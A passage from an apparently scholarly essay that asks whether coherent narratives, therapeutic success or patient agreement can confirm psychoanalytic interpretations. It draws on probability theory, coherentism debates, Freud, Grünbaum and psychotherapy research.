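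In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who had reached a verdict tended to "recognise" sentences that matched it as part of the story, including some they had never heard. An analyst who is already convinced about the baby when writing up a session that evening could make the same error.

Jurors also supply motives that no witness has mentioned. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes mock jurors who considered lawsuits against large companies and linked the events mostly by inferring what the defendants wanted. When they held a company liable, the motive they inferred most often was corporate greed. Hastie also reports a finding that mock jurors who heard a weak defence story convicted more often than those who heard none. A weak alternative can therefore make a story look better than it would alone, which matters when a case report mentions one alternative explanation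 and dismisses it in a sentence.

*Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, in which Hastie and Pennington advise judges, concludes that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility and too little to the credibility of its sources. Sources matter because two pieces of evidence may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

### When agreement counts

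Suppose the probability that the boy was miserable for months after the baby came home is 0.1 before anyone asks about it, which is odds of 1 to 9. His aunt then says that he was miserable. If she is four times more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false, her report multiplies the odds by four. They become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

Suppose someone then finds a letter in which a neighbour describes the same misery. If the letter is just as reliable and the neighbour formed her own opinion, it multiplies the odds by four again. The odds are now 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64, so two rather weak sources have made an unlikely claim more likely than not.

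But if the neighbour never met the boy and was repeating what the aunt had told her, the letter would agree with the aunt whether or not the aunt was right, so the probability would stay at 0.31. The two documents look the same in both cases, so judging how much their agreement is worth requires finding out where the neighbour got her information.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose each woman would report misery 80% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't, and there is an even chance that the neighbour was copying. The letter is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the claim's probability rises to 0.40.

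### Many clues from one analyst

An analyst may feel that dozens of independent clues support the story about the baby. The man dreamt of a locked nursery, sulked before the summer break, misremembered his sister's birthday and told a sour joke about cuckoos. Suppose there are 20 clues like these, and each is only 1.3 times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. If the clues were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.3²⁰, or about 190, and raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.95. If they all came from a single influence that is only 1.3 times more likely when the story is true, the probability would rise only to 0.13.

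These clues probably aren't independent, because one analyst prompted, selected and recorded them all. The analyst could have introduced what Spence called narrative smoothing at every stage. The cuckoo joke may be a real clue, but its appearance in the notes is weaker evidence than it seems.

The number of clues therefore matters less than how many independent ways they were gathered. A remark about newcomers that the patient made before the analyst had thought of the baby is stronger evidence than ten made afterwards. The aunt's memory is also stronger evidence than those later remarks, if someone asks her an open question without first telling her the theory. Another reader could sort session transcripts by theme without knowing which theme the analyst favoured. The patient would still be the source of all the transcripts, but the analyst's hopes would no longer determine which remarks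 counted.

### What philosophers have proved

Philosophers have studied the link between coherence and probability because of coherentism, the theory that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Many modern coherentists treat coherence as a sign of truth, which is the claim a mathematical result could threaten. They typically don't define truth as coherence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

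In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely that all of them are true. For example, the man has kept one friend for eleven years even though that friend married, which fits badly with the theory that he drops anyone who finds somebody new. The analyst could repair this by adding that the man sees this friend as a father, so the friend's marriage doesn't feel like losing his mother. This addition makes the set of beliefs more coherent but less probable, for the same reason that the feminist bank teller is less probable than the bank teller. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts the proof but defends coherentism against the conclusion they drew from it.

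Klein and Warfield's proof relies on little more than the rules of probability, but it compares a larger set of beliefs with a smaller one and does not account for where the beliefs came from. A coherentist could reasonably ask for a fairer comparison between sets that start out equally probable and come from equally good sources.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe coherence as a property that, other things being equal, boosts our confidence in what independent and partly reliable sources tell us. But in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they proved that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence can match our confidence in every case if the ranking depends only on how probable the claims are, individually and in combination.

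An invented example with three claims shows why. Let a₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. A separate source then reports each claim, and each report is k times likelier if its claim is true. The probability that all three claims are true becomes:

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/k + a₂/k² + a₃/k³)

Now compare two stories with the same chance of being wholly true at the start.

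| Number of false claims | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| Three | 60% | 10% |

With good sources, where k is 10, the reports raise the probability of story A to 82% and story B to 85%. With poor sources, where k is 2, A reaches 33% and B only 30%. B therefore deserves more confidence if the sources are good, and A if they are poor. A measure based only on the probabilities of the claims can't reflect this change, because the claims are the same in both situations. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the risk is mainly a single false claim, which is more likely in A. Two mistakes are common with poor sources, and B is far more likely to contain two false claims.

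Agreement among the sources still helped, since the reports raised the probability of each story well above 10%. But even when everything else is equal, the more coherent of two stories doesn't always deserve more confidence.

Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005), where he denies that "more coherence means a higher likelihood of truth other things being equal". His argument assumes that the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, that each source has some credibility, and that coherence depends only on probabilities. A reviewer of the book objects that some coherentists include explanatory connections in coherence, and that these may not reduce to probabilities. An analyst might well agree, since his story coheres mostly through the explanations it offers. But "the baby explains the dread" is one of the claims in dispute, so he can't use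 it as independent evidence for the rest.

Two reports that are worthless individually can also be informative when they agree, under certain conditions. A report is worthless if it is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, because it then multiplies the odds by one. Two such reports multiply the odds by one twice, so their agreement appears to be worthless too. The philosopher Michael Huemer once used this argument against coherentism, but in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he points out that it assumes that, once we fix whether the claim is true, one witness's report makes no difference to the chance of the other's. In *Weak bayesian coherentism*, Huemer (2007) argues that coherentists can reject assumptions of this sort, and derives a general condition under which agreement between two worthless sources is informative.

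For example, suppose ten people, including Smith, are equally likely to have committed a robbery. There is a 10% chance that the robber wore no disguise, in which case every witness names the right person. Otherwise, the disguise makes each witness rule out the real robber and pick one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, that isn't evidence against him, because the chance of it is 10% whether or not he did it. But if two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both name Smith, their agreement is evidence. If he is guilty, the chance of this is still 10%, because both would be right if there was no disguise. If he is innocent, it is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.1%. Their agreement is nine times more likely if Smith is guilty, so it raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%.

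Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, finds another exception when testimonies agree on incidental details. If the aunt and the neighbour both mention a green suitcase in the hallway, it is hard to believe they each made it up.

Huemer is right that agreement can be stronger evidence than the simplest calculation suggests. But in the robbery case, this is because two witnesses are unlikely to name the same innocent person by chance. If a detective had shown them both Smith's photograph beforehand, their agreement would be unremarkable. Much the same is true when an analyst expects a baby and finds twenty signs of one.

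### The two analyses of Mr. Z

Even evidence from independent sources can leave two stories equally well supported. The best-known example in psychoanalysis is Kohut's (1979) *The Two Analyses of Mr Z*. Kohut reports that he first gave Mr Z a classical Freudian analysis. Mr Z returned five years later, when Kohut was developing self psychology, and Kohut analysed him again and understood him quite differently. Chessick (1985), in *Kohut's Clinical Case Presentations*, suggests that Kohut may have written the paper to answer critics who found that his earlier case sketches were too short and gave too little evidence.

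Mr. Z's father left the family when his son was small and later came back. Towards the end of the first analysis, Mr. Z dreamt that his father was at the door, loaded with gift-wrapped parcels, and that he himself was terrified and tried to keep his father out. Kohut at first read the dream as hostility toward a returning rival. In the second analysis he decided that the boy had longed for a strong father, and that the dream showed his panic at being offered everything at once.

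Both readings cover the parcels, the door and the terror. To compare them, one has to ask how likely the dream was under each:

odds after the dream = odds before × P(dream | first story) / P(dream | second story)

If the dream was equally likely under both stories, the fraction is one and the odds don't change, however neatly either story explains the parcels. A hundred more dreams of the same kind wouldn't change them either. If Kohut could have fitted either story just as easily to a dream in which Mr. Z threw the door open, that story didn't really predict the dream Mr. Z had.

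Kohut conducted both analyses and wrote up both after changing his mind, which limits the case's value as a comparison of two theories on a single patient. The patient may also have been Kohut himself, as his son was convinced. In a biographical sketch, IAPSP, an association of self psychologists, calls the paper an "autobiographical case history" and identifies Mr. Z's camp counsellor with a tutor whom Kohut's mother had hired for her lonely son. Kohut's biographer Charles Strozier also believed that Mr. Z was Kohut, though he admitted that nobody will ever know for certain. The subtitle of Strozier's (1999) article on the case refers to the use "(and abuse?)" of case material.

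If Mr. Z was Kohut, the second story could still be true, since people are sometimes right about themselves. But the patient's apparent agreement with his analyst would not be independent support for it, because both would be Kohut, just as the neighbour's letter only repeated the aunt's opinion.

For the man who drops his friends, the stories about the baby and the house move both predict that he will go quiet when Tom finds a climbing partner, so each new silence supports both equally. The stories differ on his life before he was eleven. If the baby caused the trouble, he was probably already dropping friends at eight, but if the house move caused it, he may have had no trouble at that age. A school report from when he was eight could therefore shift the odds between the two stories in a way that another year of sessions about Tom could not.

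## Whether a helpful interpretation must be true

Freud thought that their patients' recovery gave analysts better evidence than school reports could. If an analyst had told the man a false story about a baby, Freud would have expected the man to keep dropping his friends.

### Freud's argument from cures

Freud made this case in his introductory lectures of 1917. He had just admitted that patients accept interpretations largely because of their attachment to the analyst, and that hypnotic suggestion relies on the same force. He imagined a listener asking, fairly, whether the discoveries of psychoanalysis were suggestions too. Von Eckardt quotes his reply that a doctor can easily convert a patient to a mistaken theory, but this "only affects his intelligence, not his illness". The patient will resolve his conflicts, Freud said, only if the ideas he is given "tally with what is real in him".

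Grünbaum named this the tally argument and reconstructed it roughly as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
2. Only correct insight can bring about a lasting cure.
3. This patient's analysis cured him.
4. So his analyst's interpretations of the neurosis were correct.

The word "lasting" matters because Freud knew that suggestion could remove symptoms for a while. In the same lecture he described a woman whose severe condition he had cleared up with a short course of hypnosis. It came back when she took a dislike to him, went away after they made up, and returned when she turned against him again. He thought an analytic cure was different because the analyst examines the patient's attachment and dissolves it before treatment ends. He argued that a recovery that continues afterwards can't depend on the attachment.

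Von Eckardt calls the argument logically valid, but its first two premises imply only that a cured patient received some correct insight. They don't identify which of the hundreds of interpretations in a long analysis were correct. Freud filled this gap by asserting that the doctor's wrong guesses drop out in the course of the analysis. Spence gave reasons to expect wrong guesses to persist, since a patient who takes one up may go on producing material that fits it.

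Grünbaum rejected the argument but admired it, and said the thinking behind it made Freud "a sophisticated methodologist". Derksen (1992), in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, replied that the same reasoning would make modern evangelists sophisticated methodologists too. An evangelist might argue that only true faith brings lasting peace, that his converts have found lasting peace, and that their faith must therefore be true. Derksen also denied that the argument was as important to Freud as Grünbaum claimed, and described it as one of many that Freud used against his critics.

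The 1917 lecture gives Derksen some support. Freud went on to cite psychotic patients, whom he considered beyond an analyst's influence, and said that they openly voice the fantasies he had inferred in his neurotic patients. So Grünbaum may have refuted an argument that Freud did not need. But anyone who infers from a patient's recovery that an interpretation is true still needs something like the second premise.

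### Other ways to get better

The second premise is false if people recover from neuroses without any insight. Some do so without treatment, which is called spontaneous remission, and Freud conceded that this happens. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck began a long campaign against psychoanalysis on these grounds. He argued that no adequate study had shown that more than two thirds of patients in analysis improved, or that they improved at a higher rate than a suitable untreated group. He later accepted that different disorders clear up at different speeds, so researchers have to compare treated and untreated people with the same diagnosis.

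Other people recover with therapies that don't aim at insight into childhood. A behaviour therapist might ask the man to answer every message within a day and write down what happened, without mentioning his mother. Grünbaum reviewed the research around 1980 and concluded that many kinds of psychotherapy were better than nothing, and that either they all did equally well or behavioural treatment did better. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* describes one explanation, which is that most therapies share a core of helpful processes despite their different techniques.

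A defender of Freud could say that these treatments remove a symptom without removing its cause. Freud said something like this about hypnosis, after which the old illness often returned or another took its place. If so, people who recover without insight should relapse or develop new symptoms more often than people who recover in analysis, and the defender would have to show that they do.

Without the second premise, a recovery can still be evidence for an interpretation, but how strong it is depends on how often patients recover after false interpretations. Suppose the story about the baby has a probability of 0.1 before treatment, and that 60% of patients recover when their analyst's story is true. If patients with false stories never recovered, a recovery would prove the story true. If 20% of them recovered, a recovery would raise the probability to 0.25. If 50% did, the probability would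 rise only to 0.12. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because nobody has sorted a large number of patients by whether their analysts were right.

Even a treatment that beats spontaneous remission may not work the way its practitioners believe. Grünbaum distinguished a treatment's characteristic factors, which its theory credits with the cure, from its incidental ones. He called a treatment an inadvertent placebo for a disorder if its characteristic factors do nothing for that disorder but the therapist and the patient believe they do. The patient may still get better.

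For the man with the friends, the characteristic factor is insight into how his sister's birth affected him. The incidental factors include several hours a week, for years, of undivided attention from someone who reliably turns up. That attention might be an excellent treatment for a man who dreads being replaced, and it would work equally well if his sister's birth had nothing to do with his dread.

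*Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* reads Freud more sympathetically, as making a risky claim about what his explanation of the cures implied. Freud never showed that the implications held. But the paper credits him with drawing attention to a distinction researchers often neglect, between testing whether a therapy works and testing the theory of why it works.

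### Near misses and placebo insights

Some analysts already suspected that false interpretations could help patients. In *The Therapeutic Effect of Inexact Interpretation* (1931), the British psychoanalyst Edward Glover noted that analysts kept discovering new unconscious fantasies that they thought it important to interpret, yet their predecessors had cured patients without knowing about these fantasies. Either the discoveries mattered less than analysts supposed, or incomplete and mistaken interpretations had done some good.

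Glover's explanation used Freud's idea that a symptom is a disguised substitute for something the patient can't bear. He suggested that an inexact interpretation offers the patient a better substitute. It is close enough to the real source of anxiety to relieve some of it, but still lets the patient avoid that source. Suppose the man's worst secret is that he once wished his baby sister dead, and an analyst tells him that he was sad about losing his mother. He can now feel sad, which is easier to bear than the murderous wish, and he needs the symptom less.

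This account is a problem for the tally argument because it predicts that some patients will improve on ideas that don't tally with what is real in them. Glover remained a Freudian and thought that exact interpretation did something inexact interpretation could not. But he described inexact interpretation as if he already knew the real source of the patient's anxiety. An analyst in the middle of a treatment doesn't know it, and would see the same relief after either kind of interpretation.

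The Canadian philosopher David Jopling went further in *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* (2008). He used the term placebo insight for an apparent discovery about oneself that helps despite being inaccurate. It might give a frightened person hope, make a confusing life seem orderly, or strengthen a patient's confidence in the therapist. Jopling
applied the idea of a placebo to the insight itself, while Grünbaum had applied it to a whole treatment. A placebo insight feels like any other insight, so the patient can't identify it by introspection.

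If Glover was right, an interpretation has to come fairly near the truth to have this effect, so one that is nearly right should help more than a wild guess. If insights work only as placebos, accuracy should matter only insofar as it makes an interpretation more convincing. Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by testing whether patients do better when their therapists' interpretations are more accurate, if they could measure accuracy.

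### What "accuracy" measured

The best-known attempt is *The Accuracy of Therapists' Interpretations and the Outcome of Dynamic Psychotherapy* (1988), by Paul Crits-Christoph, Andrew Cooper and Lester Luborsky. They studied 43 patients in psychodynamic therapy, which descends from psychoanalysis and is usually shorter. Judges read session transcripts and picked out the stories each patient told about other people. From these stories, they worked out the patient's core conflictual relationship theme, which consists of what the patient wishes for, how others respond, and how the patient then responds. Judges also rated how closely the therapist's interpretations matched the theme.

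Patients improved more when the interpretations matched what they wished for and how they expected others to respond. The association remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how well patient and therapist worked together and for general errors in technique.

For the man with the friends, the theme might be that he wants to come first with someone, the other person turns to somebody new, and he goes cold. An analyst who said "you want to come first with Tom, and you expect him to prefer his climbing partner" would score well. The score would be the same whether the baby, the house move or his temperament had made him this way, because the judges compared the interpretation with a theme in the transcripts, not with the patient's past.

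"Accuracy" in this study therefore meant how well an interpretation fit the themes in a patient's stories. A theme that recurs in stories about several different people is decent evidence of how the patient sees his relationships now. The study therefore has some bearing on whether it helps to be right about his current view of relationships, but not on whether it helps to be right about his childhood.

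Few researchers have followed this up. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) found 18 usable samples with 1,011 patients. Only two of the studies rated the accuracy or quality of interpretations, Crits-Christoph's and a 1986 study of three patients by George Silberschatz and his colleagues. In the 1986 study, clinical judges rated how well each interpretation suited the patient, and the researchers checked whether the patient then became more emotionally engaged with what he or she was saying. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient who eventually did best, 0.28 for one with a moderately good outcome, and 0.25 for the one who did poorly. The pattern is interesting, but it comes from only three people, and the judges had no independent access to the patients' histories either.

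Zilcha-Mano and colleagues nevertheless write in a summary for clinicians that good outcomes are associated especially with interpretations that "accurately capture the origins of the patient's suffering". The studies don't support the word "origins". A therapist who read only the summary could easily think that researchers had compared interpretations with what happened to patients as children.

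### How often therapists interpret

Most of the other research concerns how much therapists interpret. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found mixed results at the end of treatment across 12 studies, with some benefit, some neutral findings and some signs of harm in particular situations. They also counted ten positive, six neutral and four negative associations within sessions. All four negative associations came from a study of 24 patients in which interpretations tended to accompany strains in the alliance.

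A later meta-analysis from the same group combined 16 studies with 897 patients, according to Simply Psychology's *Association Between Interpretations and Psychotherapy Outcome*. It found a correlation of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.11) between interpretation and symptoms at the end of treatment, so patients who received more interpretation tended to have fewer symptoms. The correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation between patients (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and Simply Psychology describes it as comparable to the figure for the alliance.

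The studies were correlational, so the interpretations may not have caused the improvement. Therapists might interpret more when a patient is already doing well and seems able to tolerate interpretation. Also, 14 of the 16 studies measured the frequency or intensity of interpretations and only one measured accuracy, so the correlation could be the same even if half of those interpretations were false.

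Researchers have also studied insight itself. *Validation of the Psychological Insight Scale* cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate association between insight and outcome in psychodynamic, cognitive-behavioural and counselling treatments. This sounds closer to Freud's claim, because "insight" ordinarily implies truth, but psychologists have to score insight by what they can observe. In one definition that Zilcha-Mano and colleagues quote, the client expresses self-understanding and "can articulate patterns or reasons for behaviors, thoughts, or feelings". A patient who gave a fluent but wrong account of why he drops his friends would meet this definition. Such research would therefore count Jopling's placebo insights as insights, and they would help to produce the association.

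A small 2020 study suggests that patients may not need the therapist to supply an explanation. Clara Hill and her colleagues looked at 18 sessions with trainee therapists and compared interpretations with open questions that invited the patient to think about what something meant. They found no significant difference in how much insight followed (p = 0.69), though with so few sessions they could have missed a real one. If the result holds up, some of the benefit of an interpretation may come from prompting the patient to think, which a false interpretation can also do.

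### The Norwegian trial

An experiment can show whether interpretations cause improvement. In *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 100 patients in Norway to a year of weekly therapy with or without transference interpretations. These interpretations link the patient's troubles to the relationship with the therapist. Most of the patients had depression or anxiety, and nearly half met the general criteria for a personality disorder. The same seven therapists treated both groups after up to four years of training to provide both treatments, and raters listened to recordings to check that they followed the assigned one.

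Both groups received interpretations. Høglend and colleagues give the example of a patient who has had a headache since a colleague left her with too much of the work. A therapist in either group might suggest that the patient finds it hard to complain to the colleague, and that the headache builds up instead. Only a therapist in the transference group would add that the patient may feel the therapist isn't doing his share either.

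On average, the addition made no detectable difference. Clinicians rated the patients' relationships, insight, tolerance of feelings and ability to solve problems on scales where 71 or more counts as normal functioning. The transference group rose from 62.9 to 69.7 and the other group from 63.3 to 69.4. The groups also did not differ significantly in general functioning, in the problems patients reported with other people, or in their symptoms.

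The researchers had planned to look separately at patients with a history of less mature relationships. They expected transference interpretations to suit these patients less well, but found the reverse. Among these 44 patients, those who received transference interpretations finished 3.2 points higher on the main scale, or about half a standard deviation (effect size 0.54). The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 5.8, and the p-value was 0.08, which counted as significant only because the researchers had set a looser threshold than usual for subgroups. The effect may well be real, but someone should repeat the trial before therapists rely on it.

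Whatever its size, the effect concerns the use of transference interpretations, not their truth. Nobody investigated whether the headache came from anger at the colleague, anger at the therapist or a physical cause such as a badly adjusted chair. The patients who benefited may have done so because the interpretations were true, or because they could, for the first time, discuss a relationship calmly with the other person in it.

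To test whether an interpretation must be true to help, researchers would need to know which interpretations were correct. They could hardly give patients false ones on purpose, but they could collect school reports and relatives' memories after treatment. Judges who didn't know how the patients had fared could rate how well this evidence supported each analyst's story, and the researchers could then check whether patients with better-supported stories had done better. Such a study would still be correlational, but it would address Freud's second premise more directly than any of these studies does.

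### Whether the patient has to believe it

Spence's account suggests that a patient doesn't have to think an interpretation true for it to help. As Sass explains in *Partisan Review*, Spence thought the cure comes less from the patient's belief in an interpretation than from a suspension of disbelief. Critics use that phrase for what readers do with poems and novels, as when a reader is moved by a novel without stopping to ask whether its hero existed.

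Sass replies that patients have more at stake, because the story is about their own lives. Someone overwhelmed by grief or fear, or by a memory he can't doubt, may find composing a good story beside the point. A man who has lost most of his friends wants to learn what is wrong, which he doesn't need from a novel.

Sass also notices that Spence never says whether analysts should tell their patients how rarely they can establish historical truth. He doubts that analysts could keep this secret, because psychoanalytic ideas have spread so widely through the culture. He also thinks it would be wrong to try, and calls such concealment "a kind of cynical shamanism". Sass mentions two family therapists who were less troubled by invention, Jay Haley and Paul Watzlawick. They recognised that even an entirely fictional account of what is going on between people can change how those people behave, and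 tried to make use of this.

If Sass is right that an interpretation helps only while the patient believes it, a therapist who doubts her own stories has a problem of consent. The baby story may stop working if she tells the man that it is probably unprovable. If she doesn't tell him, he agrees to years of treatment thinking he will find out why he drops his friends, when she is giving him a story she values because it helps.

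The misunderstanding could also harm other people. The man might reproach his mother, now in her eighties, for deserting him, or tell his sister that her birth spoiled his life. If the story is false, they suffer for something that never happened, and neither of them agreed to the treatment.

Careful wording only partly solves this. Like Spence, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues advise therapists to offer interpretations as tentative hypotheses, and they also advise making the reasons for them clear. This is good advice, but a patient who hears "I wonder if you felt deserted" will probably gather that the therapist is unsure and hopes to find out, not that she thinks nobody can find out or that she would be content with the story whether or not it is true.

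### An honest narrative therapist

A therapist who shares Spence's doubts can avoid deceiving the man by being open about them. In the first session, she could tell him that they are unlikely to discover what he felt at three. She could explain that she will suggest ways of making sense of his life that fit what he does know, and that he should keep one only if it helps him notice or do something new. He can then accept or refuse that kind of treatment.

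She could add that he arrived with a story of his own, in which he is a cold person who gets bored with people. Nobody has established that story either. Hers has to fit the known facts at least as well as his, and it leaves him freer to answer Tom's messages. A critic who tells her to give him the truth instead is asking for something she mostly can't supply. In practice, his alternative may be an analyst who tells him the same story about the baby with more confidence than the evidence allows.

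She would make firm claims only about things he can check, such as whether he goes quiet when friends find someone new. She would use the baby only as an image for how that feels, and would ask him not to confront his family on the basis of it.

This answers the charge of shamanism, but Sass's psychological worry remains, since the story may help a patient less if the patient knows it may be only a story. Therapists could test this by randomly assigning willing patients to hear either the usual "I wonder if" or a frank statement that the story may never be more than a story, and then comparing their outcomes. If the second group did as well, narrative therapists could be candid without making the therapy less helpful. If it did worse, part of the usual benefit would depend on a belief that these therapists can't honestly encourage.

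## Whether the person's agreement confirms the interpretation

Both the candid therapist and the confident one will want to know what the man thinks of the story about the baby. Suppose he is silent for a while and then says, "Yes, that's it." His agreement would impress most people, since he was there at the time and the story is about his own mind.

Freud knew that critics distrusted this kind of agreement. His 1937 paper on constructions opens with the accusation that analysts treat patients on the principle of "Heads I win, tails you lose". On this principle, the analyst takes a patient's agreement as proof that he is right, and takes disagreement as resistance, which also proves him right.

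### What Freud counted as confirmation

Freud answered that a plain yes proves little. The patient may have recognised something true, but he may also be agreeing to end the discussion before it reaches something worse. Freud gave a no even less weight. He thought the patient is occasionally right to disagree, but far more often is resisting or senses that the analyst has left something out. Every construction leaves something out, so the analyst can infer from a no only that the construction is incomplete.

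He relied instead on what patients did next. A yes gained value if the patient then recalled new memories that extended the construction. He also trusted the remark "I've never thought of that", which he translated as "Yes, you're right this time", that is, about the unconscious. He valued associations that resembled the construction and slips that undercut a denial. One patient, told that he considered a fee too high, intended to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings", a smaller sum.

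Probability theory gives a way to check whether such rules are fair. Let H be the construction:

P(H) = P(yes) × P(H | yes) + P(no yes) × P(H | no yes)

Suppose a construction has a 0.3 probability of being true, half of all patients would say yes to it, and a yes raises the probability to 0.4. Then the absence of a yes must lower it to 0.2, because the two outcomes have to average to the original 0.3. An analyst who counts agreement in favour of a construction therefore can't treat every other response as neutral.

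Freud's rules are fairer than the accusation implies. He said that if a patient answers neither yes nor no and nothing further develops, the analyst should conclude that the construction was wrong and admit it. But the reaction might only be late, and Freud set no limit on how long to wait. He compared analysts to a servant in a farce who answers every question with "All will become clear in the course of future developments." In patients who resist getting better, he also took a sudden worsening as a sign that the construction was at least nearly right. That leaves indifference as the main evidence against a construction, and a man told that he once wished his baby sister dead is unlikely to be indifferent, whether or not the claim is true.

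The indirect confirmations are also weaker than Freud thought. He told a patient who dreamt of "Jauner" that the name stood for "Gauner". The patient objected that the idea was "jewagt", meaning "gewagt" (far-fetched), and Freud was delighted that he had made the same swap of J for G. But the patient had just heard two words that differ only in that letter and may have been echoing them, so the slip would have been better evidence if he had made it before Freud suggested the interpretation.

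Freud's other example comes from outside analysis. A colleague brought in his young wife, who was refusing to sleep with him, and Freud warned her that this could damage her husband's health or break up the marriage. The colleague interrupted to say that an Englishman whose brain tumour Freud had diagnosed "has died too". Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right again. Perhaps it did, but then it shows only that the colleague believed him, not that the marriage was in danger. An indirect confirmation may show that a patient's agreement is sincere, but the patient can still be mistaken.

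Gagnon (1967) similarly criticized the rule that a good construction brings up more repressed material. He called it "a murky point" because the construction's validity then depends on the patient's response rather than on an event that someone could verify independently.

### The patient as judge

Freud treated the patient's response as a clue for the analyst to interpret. Habermas gave it far more authority. In passages that Von Eckardt quotes, he says that psychoanalytic interpretations hold only to the degree that patients "know and recognize themselves in these interpretations". A physicist applies the law of thermal expansion to a metal bar, but a patient has to apply the analyst's story to his own life. Habermas thought that this self-reflection tests the interpretation, and he expected it to bring back memories and ease the patient's symptoms.

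On Von Eckardt's reading, Habermas thought a patient's acceptance was enough to establish an interpretation, but that rejection wasn't enough to refute it, because the patient's resistances might be too strong. Habermas saw this as a difference from natural science, where he believed a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis. Grünbaum replied that a failed prediction doesn't automatically refute a hypothesis in physics either, since the fault may lie in another assumption, such as one about the instruments. He was right, but a physicist who blames an instrument is expected to find something wrong with it, and an analyst who blames resistance likewise needs some sign of it besides the patient's rejection.

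Grünbaum also objected that Habermas had assumed what he needed to show, by using the harmless-sounding phrase "testing through self-reflection" to mean that only the patient can judge whether an interpretation applies. Freud, by contrast, thought that the material as a whole could sometimes justify an analyst in upholding a construction even while the patient denied it. According to Von Eckardt, the psychoanalysts Helmut Thomä, Horst Kächele and Morris Eagle also rejected Habermas's account because it didn't match what happens in treatment.

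Part of Habermas's view holds despite these objections. If the man can't recognise himself in the story about the baby, it probably won't free him from anything, and his analyst shouldn't press it on him. But a person can also recognise himself in a false interpretation. In a classroom demonstration in the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each of them that it was an individual one. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Many eldest children would presumably recognise themselves in Freud's construction about a new baby too.

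### How agreement can come from the analyst

Grünbaum's main objection to relying on the patient was suggestion. In the précis of his 1984 book, he says that clinical data tend to be products of the analyst's "self-fulfilling expectations". Von Eckardt lists three kinds of finding that Grünbaum examined: free associations, a patient's eventual agreement with an interpretation the patient first resisted, and recovered memories of early life. Grünbaum concluded that the analyst's influence considerably contaminates all three.

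As Spence pointed out, an analyst can exert this influence without meaning to, and the patient adapts to it. Free association doesn't prevent this, because the patient has agreed only to stop censoring himself and can still hear which of his remarks interest the analyst.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum answered an October 1980 essay by the critic Edward Rothstein. He wrote that what looks like self-discovery "reflects the patient's conversion to the therapist's interpretation". He cited a 1970 paper by the analyst Judd Marmor as evidence that the therapist's influence heavily contaminates free associations.

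Grünbaum argued that analysts have no reliable way, from inside the treatment, to tell material contaminated by suggestion from the rest. He didn't claim that every interpretation a patient accepts under pressure is false, and the possibility of suggestion doesn't show that it happened in a given treatment. But it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the analyst, who wants to use the patient's agreement as evidence.

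A defender of analysis might accept all this about patients still in treatment but argue that those who have finished it are better at observing themselves, so they can look back and confirm what the analyst told them. Rothstein, who disagreed with Grünbaum about much else, thought this argument was circular, because the test of whether a patient's introspection has become trustworthy is whether his reports agree with psychoanalytic theory.

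Grünbaum argued in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1988) that even if an analyst never influenced anyone, free association couldn't establish causes. He complained that his critics kept missing this problem, which is separate from the problem of suggestion.

### Stockings and faces

A patient who says "yes, that's why I do it" is reporting a cause inside his own mind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, questioned whether people can observe such causes. They reviewed evidence that people may be unaware of something that influenced them, or may notice it without knowing that it affected them. They proposed that people asked to explain a response draw on general beliefs about what would plausibly cause it rather than look inward, even if they feel as though they do.

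In their best-known study, researchers posing as market surveyors in a shopping mall asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020).

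Grünbaum used this work to challenge the patient's testimony. If people explain themselves with whatever theory their culture provides, a patient in analysis can also use his analyst's theory. He could sincerely report that he drops friends because of the baby, and believe he had learned this by introspection, when he was only repeating what his analyst taught him. Nisbett and Wilson thought people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only when the theory they borrowed is correct.

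Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how people explain their own choices. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than about a quarter even when counting everyone who later said that something had seemed odd.

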